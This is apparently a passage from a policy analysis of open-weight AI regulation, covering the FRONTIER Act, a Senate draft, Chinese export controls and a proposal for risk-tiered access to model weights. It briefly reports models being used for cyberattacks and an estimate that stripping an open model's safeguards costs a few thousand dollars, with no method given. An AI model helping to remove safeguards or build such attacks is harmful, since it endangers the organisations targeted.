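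The committees also warn about dependence on Chinese models. Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as partly "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making foreign users reluctant to leave. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The argument extends Carrez's prediction about single vendors to a whole country's industry. The worry is reasonable for future models, but a company that downloaded an earlier model under the MIT licence can still use it on those terms.

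The committees also fear misuse. They report that an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks on software without help. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

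Several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea were hacked in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The danger they raise is serious, but it is an argument against publishing such a model anywhere, since stopping Airbnb from using Chinese models would not have protected the South Korean banks.

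The committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese models. The others cover finding out which models American organisations are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies. Hedlin also wants an American alternative, for safety reasons, and would make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. A good American model might persuade Airbnb to use it, but it would not stop a criminal from choosing a Chinese one.

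### What Washington has done since

The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that the government had not added the models' developers to the Entity List over distillation or issued a broad new policy on the practice. It was relying instead on government purchasing bans and support for American competitors, while Anthropic made its models harder to distil.

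The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It mainly controls what Americans send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. Zhipu trained and published GLM-5.3 while on the list. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if applied at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

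The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of several proposals before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no exemption for open weights.

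A company that trains such a model would have to publish a report on its uses and risks by the time it releases the model. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A company that reached $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

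The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that offered a model on its own servers and published the weights a year later would have to report again.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. This could work well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would work only before publication, because the order binds the developer and not the people who already have copies. The proposed "kill switch" has the same limit. The verifier must report at least every six months but sets its own schedule, so it might not examine a model until the weights were public.

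Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act lets AI companies decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it. The group welcomes the power to halt a model but thinks the initial decision is too important to leave to companies with a strong incentive to release. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because their release can't be reversed.

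The bill's definitions could cause two problems. The official in charge can raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power. The count also includes any fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a hospital supplier that fine-tuned a very large published model might have to add the original training run to its own and so count as a frontier developer. The drafters probably did not intend this, and regulations under the bill could rule it out.

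Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The developer could challenge the decision in court. Of the American proposals, this one could do the most about a dangerous open-weight model, because the government could block its release before anyone had a copy. But the senators had published no text by 14 September, and they were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. It is also hard to see how an American order could stop a developer in Beijing from releasing a model.

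The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would instead promote open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and it passed a House subcommittee five days later. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would help people adopt American open models and would publish comparisons with those of foreign adversaries.

The bill defines "qualified open models" as ones that US persons developed and made available, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). By that description, Llama could qualify despite its licence, but Switzerland's Apertus could not, even though its data and training code are published. Nationality has no bearing on whether a model is open source, though a bill to compete with China has an obvious reason to consider it.

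The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. In law, a safe harbor protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. This protection could encourage American companies to publish more weights. The conditions would determine whether a developer had to test a model for misuse before receiving the protection.

### China, Europe and the G7

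China's government has promoted open models too. According to the House committees, its State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But on 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not the use of those models through a website, an app or a programming interface.

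The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so foreign users could keep the Kimi and Qwen models they have. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This suggests that a Chinese company would need permission before publishing the weights of a restricted model, and that Beijing could refuse. The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Even so, the draft partly supports the American committees' worry about dependence, because a foreign company that relies on Chinese models would be subject to the Chinese government's decisions as well as the developer's.

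European governments have a similar worry about American suppliers. In mid-2026, the European Union named a package of measures "Tech Sovereignty", and the G7 group of large economies issued a statement on AI openness around the same time. Earlier, 64 signatories had endorsed open-source AI for the public in a declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues criticise the declaration for ignoring the problems specific to advanced models.

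Özcan and colleagues also report that Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Published weights help, since a French ministry can run a model on its own computers and no foreign company can switch it off. But they don't give France the means to train the next model, and BLOOM seems to have had no successor despite French support.

### Conditions tied to risk

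In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would set the thresholds and design the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. A developer could then present a "safety case", a structured argument that combines precise claims about a model with evidence for them.

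Most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still useful to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved applicants. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use it without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

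Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common rules with two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. General scores are a poor measure of how much a model knows about pathogens, which weakens the example, and Özcan and colleagues concede that the tests don't match. The example still shows two companies making similar decisions by entirely different standards.

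Setting the thresholds would be difficult. Özcan and colleagues describe reports on biological risk from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own. But the academies examined specialised design tools and sounded fairly calm, whereas RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A safety institute would have to decide which kind of system to worry about before it could write a test.

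Z.AI and Concordia AI later proposed zones with a similar purpose, but they let the developer choose the zone. Özcan and colleagues are right to want public institutes to set the thresholds, because developers have an interest in where they are set. Their proposal is weak on enforcement. They expect a formal international standard to take too long, so the scheme would at first rely on voluntary cooperation, and a single country that stayed out could publish a model for everyone. They recognise this and want institutes in different countries to agree on their assessments.

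Verified access would also give new power to whoever approves applications. An independent researcher with no university post might struggle to get approval, and a developer that ran its own sandbox could refuse its critics. An outside body could decide applications instead, though Özcan and colleagues do not require this.

### What each policy regulates

| Policy | Status | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
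| **AI Action Plan** (US) | Published July 2025 | Use of open models, and access to computing power and data |
| **FRONTIER Act** (US) | In House committees in early September 2026 | Developers' tests and reports, including for a release of weights |
| **Senate draft** (US) | No text by mid-September 2026 | Release of the most capable models |
| **Open-Source AI Leadership Act** (US) | Passed a subcommittee in September 2026 | Use of open models, chosen by the developer's nationality |
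| **Export controls** (China) | Draft of October 2026 | Transfer of listed technologies abroad |
| ***Beyond the Binary*** | Proposal | Access to weights, according to tested risk |

None of these policies would make a developer publish its training data or share control of its project. Unlike the exemption for open models in the EU's AI Act, they also do not depend mainly on the licence.

Nearly all the models in the dispute are public source. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Meta each decide alone what to train and whether to publish it. The July letter uses "open-weight" for models and "open-source" only for software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also separates the terms, placing open-weight models between closed and open-source ones. But AsiaOne and SiliconANGLE both reported the letter as a defence of open-source AI.

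Calling a model open source when only its weights are public can make the security argument sound more convincing. The signatories argued that researchers can search for vulnerabilities in models with public weights, but SiliconANGLE explained the argument by writing that researchers can do this when a model's code is public. Weights allow a less thorough inspection than code does, and a minister who heard that a model was open source might not realise this.

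The label can also mislead a government that wants more competition. Once a model's weights are public, many companies can host it or build on it, which brings prices down, but the number of companies able to train such a model stays about the same. Özcan and colleagues note that a developer may give a model away to make that kind of AI cheap and increase demand for its other products. A subsidy for "open-source AI" could therefore strengthen a company that already dominates a neighbouring market.

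Independence from suppliers depends even more on who controls the project. Evans's bill would encourage American businesses to replace Chinese models with American ones, which might reduce Beijing's influence. But those businesses would still rely on a single company for the next version, as Llama's users did.
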